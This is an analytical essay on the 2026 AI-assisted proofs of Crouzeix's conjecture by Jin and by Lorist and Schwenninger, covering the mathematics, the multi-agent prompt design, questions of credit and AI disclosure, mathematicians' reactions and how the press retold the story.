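
The first inequality implies that m₁ is negative, and the second that each number in the sequence is at most κ times the previous one plus a fixed amount. m₁ is low enough for the multiplication to outweigh the fixed amount exactly when κ is above 2, and then mₙ is at most −(κ − 2)κⁿ. The sequence would therefore fall towards minus infinity. This is impossible because the errors Eₙ stay below a common bound, as do the powers of T, which differ from the bounded quantities 2V*QⁿV only by these errors.

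Suppose, for instance, that the best constant for some matrix were 2.2, a value the 2017 argument could not exclude, and that f and x attain it. The first inequality requires m₁ ≤ −0.44, which is compatible with the old bound m₁ ≥ −1. Later inequalities require m₂ ≤ −0.96, m₄ ≤ −4.6 and m₁₀ < −500. Since |fⁿgₙ| ≤ 1, no mₙ can be below −2.2, so the fourth power already gives a contradiction that the first power alone does not.

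Lorist and Schwenninger say they had GPT-5.6 Sol Pro review the earlier approaches to 1 + √2 and look for possible improvements to estimates with the powers fⁿ. The useful observation was that the discrepancy between one power and the next never exceeds the length d above, which does not depend on n and had already appeared in estimates of m₁. From this they obtained a preliminary result and then extracted the lemma. They state that they developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves. They also mention loose inspiration from Esterle's proof of the zero-two law for cosine functions (families of operators that obey the cosine addition formula), which uses an algebraic identity and a refined inequality to turn an approximate bound into the exact one. Schwenninger told ter Denge that Lorist had shown him results from ChatGPT that "fitted very well with those earlier insights".

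### How far the proofs are from earlier work

Jin's paper is much longer than Lorist and Schwenninger's, mainly because it also covers many other regions. The proof of his central theorem would fill only a page or two. The shorter paper is also easier to connect with what specialists knew. It doesn't use eigenvectors, the auxiliary matrix B or sampling, and a reader who knows the double-layer potential only has to learn one lemma to follow it.

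Lorist and Schwenninger say that nearly every fact in their proof was already in Crouzeix's 2007 paper. He had the positive weights, and his bound of 9.08 supplies the common bound on the errors. He had not stated explicitly that the error has the form g(A)*, which is needed to see that it commutes with f(A), and the use of the weights to define the isometry V is new. Their proof doesn't need the inequality |g| ≤ 1, the discovery behind the 2017 improvement to 1 + √2, so mathematicians could have gone almost directly from the tools of 2007 to the constant 2. The success of the 2017 argument may even have delayed the proof by drawing attention to the single pair f and g and to what convexity implies about it.

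Jin's proof starts from the same integral, and the kernel inequality is a textbook fact, but he combines them with the eigenvectors in a way that is further from the earlier work. His proof also gives more than Lorist and Schwenninger's lemma, because it bounds a weighted sum over all powers of T rather than T alone. Åhag and colleagues soon extended the sampling from one function to several. For the complete version, where f has matrix values, Lorist and Schwenninger's argument fails because the errors no longer commute with f(A).

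The two proofs that Luo posted at the end of August also begin with the double-layer potential. *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* counts the proofs by Jin, by Lorist and Schwenninger, and by Luo as three independent ones. Luo doesn't use the other theorems, but both his arguments centre on the same numbers mₙ, under other names. In one, he too shows that a norm above 2 would make the sequence unbounded. The proofs therefore contain two discoveries about method, the sampling and the sequence mₙ, and Luo found further ways to use the sequence.

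### Was the problem ripe?

Washington University in St. Louis suggests in its commentary that Crouzeix's conjecture may have been unusually "ripe", meaning that the necessary mathematics existed and only the right combination was missing. The proofs strongly support this, since neither introduces a new theory or relies on a recent deep theorem. The conjecture also gave mathematicians an exact target, and they could test intermediate claims on small matrices.

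The timing seems to support it too. The two proofs appeared eight days apart, but the discoveries were closer together. Lorist and Schwenninger's sessions with the model came just before Jin posted his paper, so his success did not prompt theirs. They spent most of the eight days turning an observation into a finished paper.

Schwenninger's history with the problem goes back about ten years. He told ter Denge that as a postdoctoral researcher at a conference in San José, he was playing with formulas in his hotel room when he should have been preparing a talk, and saw a trick that gave the constant 2.4 much more simply. This is almost certainly the short argument with K⁴ ≤ 2K³ + K², since the 2017 paper's acknowledgments include a workshop on Crouzeix's conjecture at the American Institute of Mathematics, which was then in San José. In the 2026 paper, the first power alone gives the same inequality,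 so half of the final argument was in print by 2017.

But the step from the first power to all the powers then took nine years, even though one of the people looking for it had devised the trick. The problem had its own workshop in 2017, and in 2020 six specialists, including Schwenninger, Ransford and Greenbaum, published a survey of it. As late as March 2026, *q-Numerical Ranges and Spectral Sets* (O'Loughlin and Rani, 2026) extended the proof of 1 + √2 to a related family of regions. Jin had posted a preprint on the same kind of boundary integral in February, *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel Near the Numerical Range Boundary* (Jin, 2026), so he knew at least some of the methods months before the run. Nothing in this record suggests that the problem was "ripe" in the sense that specialists were about to solve it anyway, though a short proof makes almost any problem look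 that way afterwards.

The two proofs are also weaker evidence than they seem that the problem had become easy, because both groups used models of the GPT-5.6 family within about two weeks of its general release. Their close timing may only show that the tool had become good enough. Townsend's failures point towards the tool, since the same mathematics was available during the year in which, NetEase reported, ChatGPT failed at the problem several hundred times. The two groups did reach different arguments. Jin's run proceeded without human input and led to the sampling, while two experts steered the other sessions towards the powers of f. The proofs most plausibly required both a problem whose pieces were all available and a model able to search through their combinations.

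Even experts find it hard to judge in advance which problems are in this state. After his own proof was out, Schwenninger told ter Denge that another variant of the conjecture was still open and that AI would not be able to solve it yet either. If he meant the complete version, the best-known variant then open, OpenAI's September proof soon showed he was wrong.

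## How much of the work was Jin's, and how much the model's?

Phoenix reports that once Jin had started the run, he left the model to work on its own. His part in the discovery was therefore mostly choosing the problem and writing the prompt. He modelled the prompt on one that OpenAI had published earlier in July with a proof of another old conjecture.

### The cycle double cover prompt

The cycle double cover conjecture is about graphs, which consist of points and the edges that join them. A cycle is a closed loop of edges that passes through no point twice. The conjecture is that in any graph without a bridge, one can choose a collection of cycles so that every edge lies in exactly two of them. A bridge is an edge whose removal would separate two parts of the graph, so no cycle can pass through it. In the graph formed by the corners and edges of a tetrahedron, the four triangular faces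 are such a collection, since every edge borders two of them. According to OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, Jaeger had used the same idea for all graphs that one can draw in the plane without crossings. The open cases were among the graphs that one can't draw that way.

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of the model that Jin later used, found the general proof. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton University, told Howlett that the proof was surprisingly short. Howlett adds that it mostly combined methods people had already tried, which is also true of much of the proof of Crouzeix's conjecture.

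OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains the full instructions. They begin with exact definitions and the statement to prove, then list results that do not count, such as proofs for special kinds of graph or reductions to another unproved conjecture. Most of the rest is rules for managing up to 64 agents, copies of the model that work in parallel. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described most of the prompt to Howlett as "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort".

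### What Jin kept and what he changed

Brett Wick, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, explains in the university's commentary why he thinks each part of Jin's prompt mattered. Every instruction he describes has a counterpart in OpenAI's prompt.

Jin's clearest change was to require the model to work offline. OpenAI had let its model search the web for ordinary background and standard theorems, but not for a solution or to find out whether the conjecture was still open. Phoenix writes of a "physically" disconnected environment, which can't be literally true of an online service and presumably means that the model had no web search. Without a search, the model could not look up a solution or spend time reading about other people's failed attempts, but the main papers on Crouzeix's conjecture were very probably in its training data.

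Both prompts asked for a diverse set of approaches, sorted into "approach families". OpenAI told the agent in charge to keep a register of these families, group approaches by mathematical idea rather than wording, and move agents out of crowded families. For Crouzeix's conjecture, if one agent wrote the 2017 argument in terms of matrices and another in terms of integrals, both versions would belong to the same family and end at the bound 1 + √2. Wick's explanation is that a model tends to take the first plausible idea and keep elaborating it long after it has stopped being useful.

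OpenAI's lead agent was also instructed to keep the other agents from converging too early. It was not to tell most of them which approach currently looked best, and it was to let them exchange ideas only after each group had developed its own far enough to expose the gaps. Jin kept this aim, according to Phoenix. It suited his problem because specialists had themselves converged on the 2017 argument and its single pair of functions.

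Both prompts also required some agents to attack every candidate proof. OpenAI's list of faults was specific to graphs, including closed walks that repeat an edge and so only look like cycles, and bridges that appear when one simplifies a graph. These checks are no use for matrices, so Jin had to replace them. The faults Wick lists, such as gaps and circular reasoning, would apply to any proof. Wick says the attacks are there because a model can accept an argument whose steps merely sound reasonable. Agents also had to return lemmas, equations or counterexamples rather than reports that an approach looked promising.

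OpenAI required the agents to drop any route that only restated the problem. If a route ended at a missing lemma as strong as Crouzeix's conjecture itself, they had to mark it as blocked and could reopen it only for a materially new mechanism. For example, Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford had shown that Crouzeix's conjecture would follow from their more abstract conjecture, so an agent could have reduced the problem to theirs in one line without getting any closer to a proof.

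Finally, the model had to continue until a complete proof survived the attacks. Wick thinks this mattered because a model may otherwise give up and report that the problem is open. OpenAI also told its model to spend at least eight hours before returning or giving up, which Howlett thought was perhaps the most important line in the prompt. OpenAI's model took just under an hour, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. But 64 agents can do more than sixty agent-hours of work in an hour, so the line may still have had some effect. Jin's run took about sixteen times as long, but neither Phoenix nor Wick gives the number of agents in it, so the total effort can't be compared.

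The three safeguards, diversity, hostile checking and persistence, were already in OpenAI's prompt, so most of the credit for this design belongs to OpenAI. Wick does not mention that prompt. He finds none of the safeguards exotic but thinks it notable that "someone thought to specify all three at once", and he writes that Jin had constructed something close to an autonomous research group. Jin saw that instructions written for a problem about networks could work for one about matrices, and he adapted them within seventeen days of the model's release. This showed good judgement, but it was a much smaller contribution than inventing the method.

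It is also unclear how much the prompt contributed. Townsend's failed attempts are a poor comparison because he must have made most of them with earlier models. Lorist and Schwenninger got a decisive observation from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro without a long unattended search, so the prompt was not the only way to get useful mathematics from this generation of models, at least for experts who could guide them. The prompt may have let Jin do without such guidance.

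Wick proposes an experiment that could separate these influences. It would run four versions of the strategy on the same research problem: the original, one that does not assume the conjecture is true, one in which an expert has chosen the families of approaches, and one that devotes much of its effort to finding counterexamples. He would count new lemmas and reformulations as well as complete solutions, because comparing only solved conjectures would take a great many runs.

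### Assuming that a proof exists

Both prompts contain the instruction to "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists". Wick accepts that this can help, because a model given a famous conjecture can otherwise just call the problem open, describe the partial results and stop. Howlett reports that many mathematicians have seen models do this.

Besides warning of the temptation to accept a subtle gap, Wick objects that a conjecture may be false or far beyond what the search can reach. In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, a result Phoenix mentions as a precedent for Jin's. A prompt that assumed the conjecture could be proved would have misdirected that search.

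He would instead allow three outcomes:

- a proof;
- a counterexample;
- a precisely characterised obstruction.

For the obstruction, Wick wants the model to rigorously identify "the exact theorem-strength barrier at which multiple independent approaches terminate", rather than just report that it is stuck.

Ransford and Schwenninger's example with two separate discs comes close to this. It showed that the 2017 method could not get below 1 + √2. It did not solve the problem, but it led them to the extra condition that later turned out to be sufficient. A run that returned such an example would have been well worth doing.

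But proving a barrier can be as hard as getting past it. The two-disc example covers one method, while Wick asks for a barrier common to several. A model allowed to return a barrier might also settle for a weak one, which the original instruction was meant to prevent. An outside reader would have to check the barrier as carefully as a proof.

OpenAI's prompt is inconsistent about what the model should do if no proof survives. In one place it allows the model to report its strongest rigorous result and the exact remaining gap. A few lines later it forbids returning a partial result or an isolated missing lemma. Wick's proposal would largely restore the first rule and also let the model report counterexamples. For Crouzeix's conjecture the assumption did no harm, because the conjecture was true and people checked the proof afterwards. This one favourable case doesn't show how often the same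 instruction produces a convincing false proof.

### Before, during and after the run

Jin had worked on the subject for at least five months before the run. Jin's 33-page preprint of February 2026 concerns the positive weights along the edge of a region Ω around W(A), and what happens to them as Ω shrinks to W(A). It states Crouzeix's conjecture on its first page and cites the main papers on the double-layer potential.

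The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) shows the effect. Its numerical range is the disc of radius 1/2. If Ω is the disc of radius 1/2 + ε, the smaller eigenvalue of the weight at any edge point is, apart from a constant factor,

ε / (1/2 + ε)².

For ε = 0.01 the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.038, and it tends to zero with ε, while the larger one stays near 4. Jin proved that the smallest eigenvalue also tends to zero for every matrix, at points of the edge that are not eigenvalues, and worked out how fast. Any argument that needs the weights to stay above a fixed positive number therefore fails as Ω approaches W(A).

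The July proof needs only nonnegative weights, so it does not depend on this result, and the August text does not cite the February paper. The February paper's main results do not concern the constant 2 or involve the sampling that later proved decisive. But the paper suggests that Jin had not just come across the problem when he gave it to the model. The preprint has no statement about AI at its end, so it is not a reliable measure of what he could do unaided.

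According to Townsend and Greenbaum, Jin said he did nothing during the run. Phoenix adds that the model went through tens of thousands of hypotheses, but gives no source for the number. Phoenix does not list a log of the run among the files Jin published. Nothing contradicts his account, but a log would be the natural way to confirm it.

The later work is harder to divide between Jin and the model. ChatGPT helped with the exposition, bibliography and typesetting, and Elijah Winners contributed a simplification. By August the paper also contained sharp constants for rings and for every fixed ellipse, and a proof of the conjecture O'Loughlin and Rani made in March about a related family of regions. Jin does not say in *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* whether he or the model found these results. Read literally, his statement on AI implies that he did.

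### Who proved the conjecture?

Townsend and Greenbaum named Jin as the prover in the title of their essay, and Lorist and Schwenninger also write of "Jin's proof". Jin is the paper's only author. The record supports calling the proof his to the extent that he chose the problem, set up the search, turned the result into a paper and published it. He also accepts "full responsibility" for the correctness of the mathematics, which a model can't do. The record does not show that he found the decisive step, and he does not claim that he did.

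The cycle double cover paper lists OpenAI, which ran one version of the model, as its only author. Jin ran another version with a similar prompt, and his name is on the result. In both cases, authorship went to whoever organised the search, regardless of where the mathematical idea came from.

Weisstein writes in MathWorld that Jin gave the proof, "with the key argument generated by GPT-5.6 Sol". This agrees with Jin's own statement, which is good evidence because an author has little reason to give away credit for the best idea in his paper. Other accounts credit the model with more. Phoenix reports that the run ended with the proof itself, and the blog post *Crouzeix-Conjecture has fallen* on Quantum Calculus begins from the premise that "a machine has solved a conjecture". Comparing the earliest manuscript in Jin's repository with the raw output of the run would show whether the model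 delivered an idea, a key argument or a complete proof. The published accounts do not settle this, so Weisstein's wording is the strongest that the evidence supports.

Schwenninger also pointed to the role of earlier researchers, telling ter Denge that in Jin's case "AI probably built on earlier research". The finished proof clearly does, since Jin's paper calls its boundary measure and companion function classical and cites work by Delyon and Delyon, Crouzeix and others as their sources. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell which papers shaped the model's search. The model may also have drawn on other fields. Mathematicians who study interpolation, for example, routinely evaluate kernels like Jin's at chosen points.

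Thomas Bloom had raised a similar issue about the cycle double cover proof, which he praised while criticising its lack of citations, according to The Decoder. Jin's paper does much better, with a history of the problem and its sources in the introduction. But a bibliography written after the run lists the earlier work relevant to the proof, which isn't necessarily the work the model used.

Speaking of his own paper, Schwenninger said that ChatGPT had not solved the problem but had pointed towards a path that fitted guesses he and his colleagues already had. He said the doctoral candidate Jens de Vries, who is not an author of the proof, had played a crucial role. Schwenninger is partly defending his field, but the proof supports his account because it uses the framework that he and de Vries had set out in 2025.

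### What the authors disclosed

The two papers disclose their use of AI in quite different ways.

| | Jin | Lorist and Schwenninger |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the paper | Under "Data Availability Statement", near the end | Under "AI disclosure statement", near the end |
| Model named in the paper | "OpenAI ChatGPT", with no version or mode | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, through ChatGPT |
| Dates of use | None | 25 and 26 July 2026 |
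| Prompt | Full text in the public repository | A description of the task |
| Model's mathematical contribution | The sampling points and the extra point at 0, with equation numbers | An observation about successive powers of f, with the formula |
| Authors' part | Responsibility for the mathematics and the citations | Developing, checking and writing the final proof |

A reader of Jin's paper alone would not learn of the sixteen-hour run. The abstract and introduction do not mention AI, and the statement at the end does not describe how he obtained the idea. He made up for this with the repository, which reveals more than anything Lorist and Schwenninger released. But their paper gives a better account than his, and includes the date they learned of Jin's proof so readers can judge whether it influenced them.

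Wick thinks Jin's openness is a reasonable basis for an interim norm. Under it, researchers would name the model and mode they used, publish the prompt or its substance, and state which steps someone had independently verified. They could do this on a CV or in a job talk without waiting for journals or hiring committees to make rules. Wick thinks early-career researchers would gain most, because employers will want to know what a candidate with an AI-assisted theorem actually did.

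Neither paper fully meets this standard. Jin's does not mention the checks by Townsend, Greenbaum and Crouzeix, and Lorist and Schwenninger report only that they verified the proof themselves. A sentence in each paper would have been enough. A more serious weakness is that Wick's three items leave out where each idea came from, which is what people most want to know when they divide the credit.

It is unclear who thought of the step that both proofs share, using all the powers of f at once. Jin credits the model with the sampling, but does not say who first combined the powers into a single function. Lorist and Schwenninger write that they used the model to look for improvements "in estimates involving iterates", which could mean that they suggested the powers or that the model did. Schwenninger spoke to ter Denge of "the idea of ChatGPT", which credits the model more than he and Lorist do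 in their paper. A published prompt would show whether the authors had suggested the idea to the model. If they had not, readers would also need the model's replies to tell where it came from.

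## How did mathematicians react?

Townsend and Greenbaum published the first reaction by mathematicians to Jin's proof in a mid-August essay. Phoenix reports that they described themselves as "shocked" (震惊) after reading the proof. Schwenninger gave his view in an interview with ter Denge (2026), *UT’er kraakt twintig jaar oud wiskundeprobleem*, published in Dutch on 25 August and also available in English. After the story had reached the press, Brett Wick responded in his commentary for Washington University in St. Louis, and Oliver Knill, a mathematician at Harvard University, responded in a post on the blog Quantum Calculus.

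The list of mathematicians who reacted is short, and some apparent additions are doubtful. Phoenix attributes one remark to "several mathematicians", that the model avoided the laborious estimates people had expected and reached a simple positivity condition through clever sampling. It names none of them, and the remark closely matches Townsend and Greenbaum's essay, so it probably comes from there. Knill mentions Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, but only because he wrote about Sendov's conjecture.

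The reactions of five people to Jin's proof can't represent mathematicians as a whole, so they are useful mainly for the reasons they give. Greenbaum and Schwenninger had worked on the conjecture for years, and mathematicians with strong feelings about AI are more likely to write about it than those who are indifferent. Finding out how common each view is would take a survey. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) reports a survey on AI in mathematics generally, with questions about careers and the job market, and includes a random sample of about half of the written answers.

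### A golden age for results

In the closing paragraphs of the essay, which Kottke quotes, Townsend and Greenbaum are astonished both that someone with no specialised training in mathematics was the first to solve a longstanding conjecture and that an AI system contributed the decisive idea. They write that such a contribution from AI was difficult to imagine only a few years ago, and that now "it has happened in our field."

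They expect "a golden age for results in applied mathematics", but warn in the same sentence that what it means to be an applied mathematician "may be about to dramatically change". They do not say there whether the change will be welcome or what the new role will be. Wick suggests that a mathematician may increasingly design and manage a search, which includes noticing when several arguments that look different are really the same and picking out the useful lemmas from a mass of plausible noise.

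The best argument for the golden age concerns problems that people could solve but don't, because the result wouldn't justify the work. One of these was Forsythe's conjecture, which is about the long-run behaviour of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve Ax = b for certain symmetric matrices, when it is restarted every s steps. *A Complete Resolution of Forsythe's Conjecture for Restarted Conjugate Gradients* (2026) settles the remaining cases, which had been open for decades. Its authors worked with GPT-5.6 and doubt that they would otherwise have invested the time. They write that the "cost-reward ratio would simply have been unfavourable", since the conjecture demanded a great deal of specialised labour for a modest mathematical reward.

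Crouzeix's conjecture is a less typical case. Specialists had spent years trying to prove it, and the improved constant makes little difference to most calculations. If there is a golden age, it will probably come more from the many problems like Forsythe's, which nobody was going to get round to, than from a few famous ones.

In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues that AI tools "short-circuit human understanding" and devalue mathematical knowledge, and that mathematicians should not use them. He writes about AI in general, not Jin's proof, but his is the fullest case against the optimists. Someone who accepts his argument could agree that there will be many more theorems and still think mathematics worse off, because people would understand a smaller share of what they had proved.

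That did not happen with Crouzeix's conjecture. Jin's argument is short enough for a specialist to follow line by line, and within weeks other mathematicians had simplified it, extended it and explained how it relates to the older methods. But the conjecture had unusually well-prepared readers. Crouzeix, Greenbaum, Schwenninger and others already knew where every earlier proof had fallen short, so they could see at once what was new. A theorem in a neglected area of mathematics may have no such readers, and Weinreich's objection is much stronger there.

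Wick thinks it is too early to take either side. He calls the decisive step "simultaneously exciting and unsettling" because it suggests that people had merely failed to find a path through a very large number of possible moves. But he thinks the success could also be due to an unusually suitable problem, a lucky idea, a good prompt, or a model that has crossed some threshold, and one case isn't enough to tell which. He does not think "the right response is either panic or dismissal", and he calls for experiments.

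This is a sensible way to find out what the models can do, and Wick is the only one of the five to suggest one. But models change faster than academic experiments usually run. The team that worked on Forsythe's conjecture used both GPT-5.6 and its successor, GPT-6, on the same project. Counting the lemmas that a search produces also wouldn't show whether mathematicians want to work this way, and much of Knill and Weinreich's objection is about that.

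### Does a solved problem lose its value?

Knill's reaction is the angriest. He writes on Quantum Calculus that Crouzeix's conjecture "was a beautiful problem" and is "now reduced to junk after letting Chat GPT run through it for 16 hours". He compares AI to a cancer that eats away beautiful problems, and gives Sendov's conjecture as another example. He accepts that people can still digest and verify the proof, but then says the cancer has become worse.

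The post is unreliable on the mathematics. Knill defines the spectral norm of p(A) as the square root of the sum of |p(λ)|² over the eigenvalues λ. For p(z) = z and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), this formula gives 0, but the norm is 1, as Weisstein states. For a normal matrix, the formula gives the Frobenius norm, and the conjecture would be false with that norm.

Knill's own example has the same fault. He takes the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4i) and the polynomial p(z) = z³ − z, and gives the norm of p(A) as about 54.5. That is the largest value of |p| at an eigenvalue, while the spectral norm is about 65.4. The maximum of |p| on the numerical range is about 71, as Knill says, so Crouzeix's inequality easily holds here. Knill also writes p(A) instead of A in his formula for the numerical range, though his code correctly uses A. He supposes that Jin came to the problem through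 an interest in conformal maps (maps of the plane that preserve angles), but Jin said he came to it through his research on ultrasound.

These slips don't affect Knill's complaint. He gives little argument for it, but one can make a reasonable case. An open problem is useful to people while it stays open. Crouzeix's conjecture gave a scattered group of specialists a reason to hold a workshop and write a survey together, and it gave doctoral candidates something to work on. Partial results, such as proofs for particular families of matrices, were interesting mainly because nobody had a full proof. A person who solves such a problem at least has the pleasure of doing it and learns a great deal on the way, but when a model solves it overnight, perhaps nobody gets either benefit.

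The obvious reply is that every proof ends a problem, and mathematicians don't usually call a theorem junk because someone has proved it. If Lorist and Schwenninger had found their proof a month earlier with pencil and paper, it would also have settled the conjecture and made the partial results obsolete.

There is also good evidence that this theorem is still worth thinking about. In print, Crouzeix has confirmed that the proof of his conjecture is correct and otherwise responded with more mathematics. His September paper with Greenbaum improves a tool for the case where W(A) contains 0, in which Crouzeix's inequality doesn't help with GMRES. The paper discloses Greenbaum's use of ChatGPT but takes no position on AI.

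Crouzeix and Greenbaum cut a disc around 0 out of W(A). Its radius is 1/R, where R is the largest absolute value of any point in the numerical range of the inverse matrix A⁻¹. The region that remains is a K-spectral set with

K = 2 + 2s,

where s is the share of the disc's circumference that lies inside W(A). If half of the circle lies inside, K is 3, and K is never more than 4. Their bound from 2019 was 3 + 2√3, about 6.46. If 0 is close enough to the edge of W(A), the cut breaks through the edge and the remaining region no longer surrounds 0. A polynomial with p(0) = 1 may then be smaller than 1 on the whole region, and the bound can show that GMRES converges. This is useful work on a supposedly ruined problem, and *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* is another example.

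Knill could answer that AI models are solving the new problems too. Jin's August text contains a proof of the conjecture that O'Loughlin and Rani had proposed only in March. In his interview with ter Denge, Schwenninger called the still-open variant of Crouzeix's conjecture "tempting". If he meant the complete version, mathematicians had about a month to work on it before OpenAI proved it.

The conjecture is now a theorem that people use, so "junk" is the wrong word for it. Knill is upset about a real loss, since mathematicians have fewer good problems to themselves and less time with each, but mathematics itself may not suffer. How much the loss matters depends on whether one values a problem mainly for its answer or for the years of thinking it provokes. Townsend and Greenbaum's forecast about answers and Knill's complaint about the thinking could both be right.

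### The mood at IWOTA

Schwenninger was best placed to see how other specialists reacted. In early August he was in Canada to give a keynote lecture on the attempts to prove Crouzeix's conjecture at IWOTA, the International Workshop on Operator Theory and its Applications. That same week he and Lorist posted their proof, and he spoke about the solution instead of giving the talk he had planned.

The result was "a somewhat strange atmosphere", he told ter Denge. People were glad to see such an old problem solved so conclusively, but he sensed that they were very wary of AI and afraid they would soon become redundant. The conference took place more than a week before the first press reports, so their unease was not just a response to headlines. As operator theorists, they also understood better than almost anyone what the two proofs had achieved.

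This is only Schwenninger's impression of the conference, and he gives no names or numbers. The proof of Crouzeix's conjecture was also not the only cause for concern at the time. Phoenix notes that OpenAI announced in early August that an internal version of its next model had made advances on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some of the fear Schwenninger noticed may have come from that announcement, or from other events that year.

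Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote on 24 August, again without reference to Jin's proof, that some people worry about jobs, but that those he talks to seem more worried about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics (*What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, 2026). Schwenninger sensed a fear of job losses in his audience and plays it down, but he shares the worry about how doing mathematics will change. He says it feels a little like "the end of an era" in which a mathematician could sit quietly and think about such problems, and he wants the mathematical community to discuss this properly.

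What happened to Schwenninger's keynote is a good reason to fear redundancy. He had first made progress on the problem about ten years earlier, and knew the attempts well enough to lecture on all of them. Then a doctor using a publicly available model made the lecture out of date before Schwenninger could give it. Wick, who is far from alarmed, concedes that an argument that once took an expert six months may have a very different professional value if a system can routinely produce similar ones. Universities hire and promote mathematicians largely on the basis of such arguments.

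Schwenninger replies that things won't move so quickly, and that people will always need "brainpower to keep thinking for ourselves". He has his teaching and students, and had never worked on the conjecture without interruption anyway. The point about teaching is fair, since most academic mathematicians do much more than prove theorems. His prediction about speed has held up badly, at least if the complete version was the variant he thought AI couldn't prove.

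Wick has a stronger reply, which does not depend on AI being slow. If proofs become easy to produce, he argues, the scarce skills will be deciding which questions are worth asking and seeing which proofs reveal something rather than "merely establishing a fact". Jin's case gives this some support, because a person chose the problem and it took experts to explain why the solution worked. But it doesn't show that these skills will stay scarce. According to *A Complete Resolution of Forsythe's Conjecture for Restarted Conjugate Gradients*, the team asked GPT-5.6 to extend a proof from one case to the next, and also to explain why the arguments for s = 2 and s = 3 had worked and what new behaviour to expect for larger s. The team had the judgement to ask these questions, but the model was already helping with the kind of insight that Wick hopes to reserve for people.

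Schwenninger also sounds more reassuring in the Dutch version of his interview than in the English one. Ter Denge asked him whether ChatGPT had actually solved the problem. In the Dutch text, he answers that he and Lorist did the thinking themselves, and that ChatGPT only went through the same steps again and confirmed their findings. A tool that did only that would be little threat to specialists. In the English text, he says AI pointed them towards a path, which is much closer to how he and Lorist describe its role in their paper.

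## How did the press in China and abroad tell the story?

News outlets seem to have missed Jin's proof for more than two weeks. Specialists could read about it sooner, because Lorist and Schwenninger cited it in the paper they posted on 4 August. Journalists took the story from Townsend and Greenbaum's essay.

### From one essay to many reports

The earliest of the reports appeared on NetEase at 11:49 on 13 August, seventeen days after Jin posted the proof. NetEase only hosted it. Xinzhiyuan (新智元), a Chinese outlet that covers AI, wrote it, relying so heavily on the essay that it calls Townsend and Greenbaum the original text's authors (原稿作者). The article on Phoenix likewise came from another outlet, the technology news site IT Home (IT之家). According to a notice below the article, a user of Phoenix's self-publishing platform uploaded the text and Phoenix only stores it. The reports' appearance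 on these two large portals therefore doesn't show that the portals' editors had checked anything.

Yicai Global followed at 16:14 on 14 August with two sentences in English. The *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, reported the proof the same day. Phoenix's article, posted at 23:20 that night, cites the newspaper for its central claim about the sixteen-hour run. It is less clear which other details came from the newspaper. Several of Phoenix's phrases about the run match NetEase's almost word for word, so they may not have come from the newspaper.

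Less than seven hours later, at 05:59 on 15 August, the Chinese technology site ITBear published another version, *中国医生跨界数学*. ITBear gives its source only as "the internet" (互联网), but the article follows Phoenix's closely, down to the same closing list of recent AI results. The link to "the paper" at the bottom leads instead to the essay on Townsend's website.

The reports agree on the main facts largely because they go back to the same essay, so four of them are not much better evidence than one. Even Jin's remark that he had taken only basic university mathematics may have a single origin. NetEase quotes it from his email to Townsend and Greenbaum, while Phoenix reports that he made it in an interview. He may also have spoken to the *South China Morning Post*, but reporters repeating the story could easily have changed the email into an interview.

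### Jin's name and the "4+4" programme

Phoenix's article begins with a controversy from 2025, when a series of doctors from Peking Union's "4+4" programme attracted heated discussion, "including the Jin Shanmu affair" (金山木事件). A year later, the article says, people were talking about him again. Chinese readers who remembered the controversy had already heard of the neurosurgery resident.

The article doesn't report what anyone had alleged about Jin, who had alleged it or how the matter ended. The Chinese word for "affair" can refer to almost any incident that attracts public attention, so it would be unfair to infer from this passage that Jin had done anything wrong. The other August reports don't supply these details. Yicai Global doesn't mention the programme. ITBear mentions it as a stage in his career but not the controversy. NetEase's biographical passage goes straight from geology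 to medicine, though its headline names Peking Union, which may have reminded some readers of the controversy.

The controversy seems to have influenced what Phoenix chose to report about Jin's education. Citing Baidu Baike, the article says that he entered Peking University in 2016 with a score of 622 in the national entrance exam, when the university's cut-off was 660. He had bonus points from a scheme under which universities selected some applicants themselves. Phoenix includes this in a paragraph about how far his background was from mathematics, but an exam score at about eighteen has little to do with that and would mainly interest someone who wondered whether he had deserved his place.

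A theorem about matrices, found mostly by a language model, also can't show whether a four-year medical course for graduates of other subjects is fair or adequate. That depends on how the course selects its students and how well they treat patients. Phoenix, to its credit, doesn't try to connect the proof to the merits of the course, and it doesn't return to the affair after its opening.

### How the details changed

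The history of the bound 1 + √2 became less accurate with each retelling. NetEase reported that the American Institute of Mathematics held a week-long workshop in San José in 2017, and that Crouzeix and Palencia finally brought the constant down to 2.414. Phoenix dropped the two names and wrote that the world's top experts had reached the bound after a hard week at the workshop. ITBear called it a joint effort by the international mathematical community.

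Weisstein credits the bound to Crouzeix and Palencia alone, as do Ransford and Schwenninger in *Remarks on the Crouzeix-Palencia proof* (2017). Schwenninger's account of the San José conference also contradicts the later versions, because he told ter Denge that the trick he found there simplified Crouzeix's "own second solution". If that conference was the workshop, as seems likely, its participants already had the bound when they began. The mistake matters because it makes the story more dramatic. In ITBear's version, one doctor with a chatbot improves on the joint work of the whole profession.

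All three Chinese-language reports say the model went through "tens of thousands" of hypotheses. NetEase describes tens of thousands of rounds of proposing, overturning and rebuilding, Phoenix repeats this, and ITBear calls them self-iterations. None of them gives a source. The commentary from Washington University in St. Louis, which summarises the essay's account of the run, gives no such figure, though at the end it refers loosely to "thousands of possible ideas" that systems of this kind can explore.

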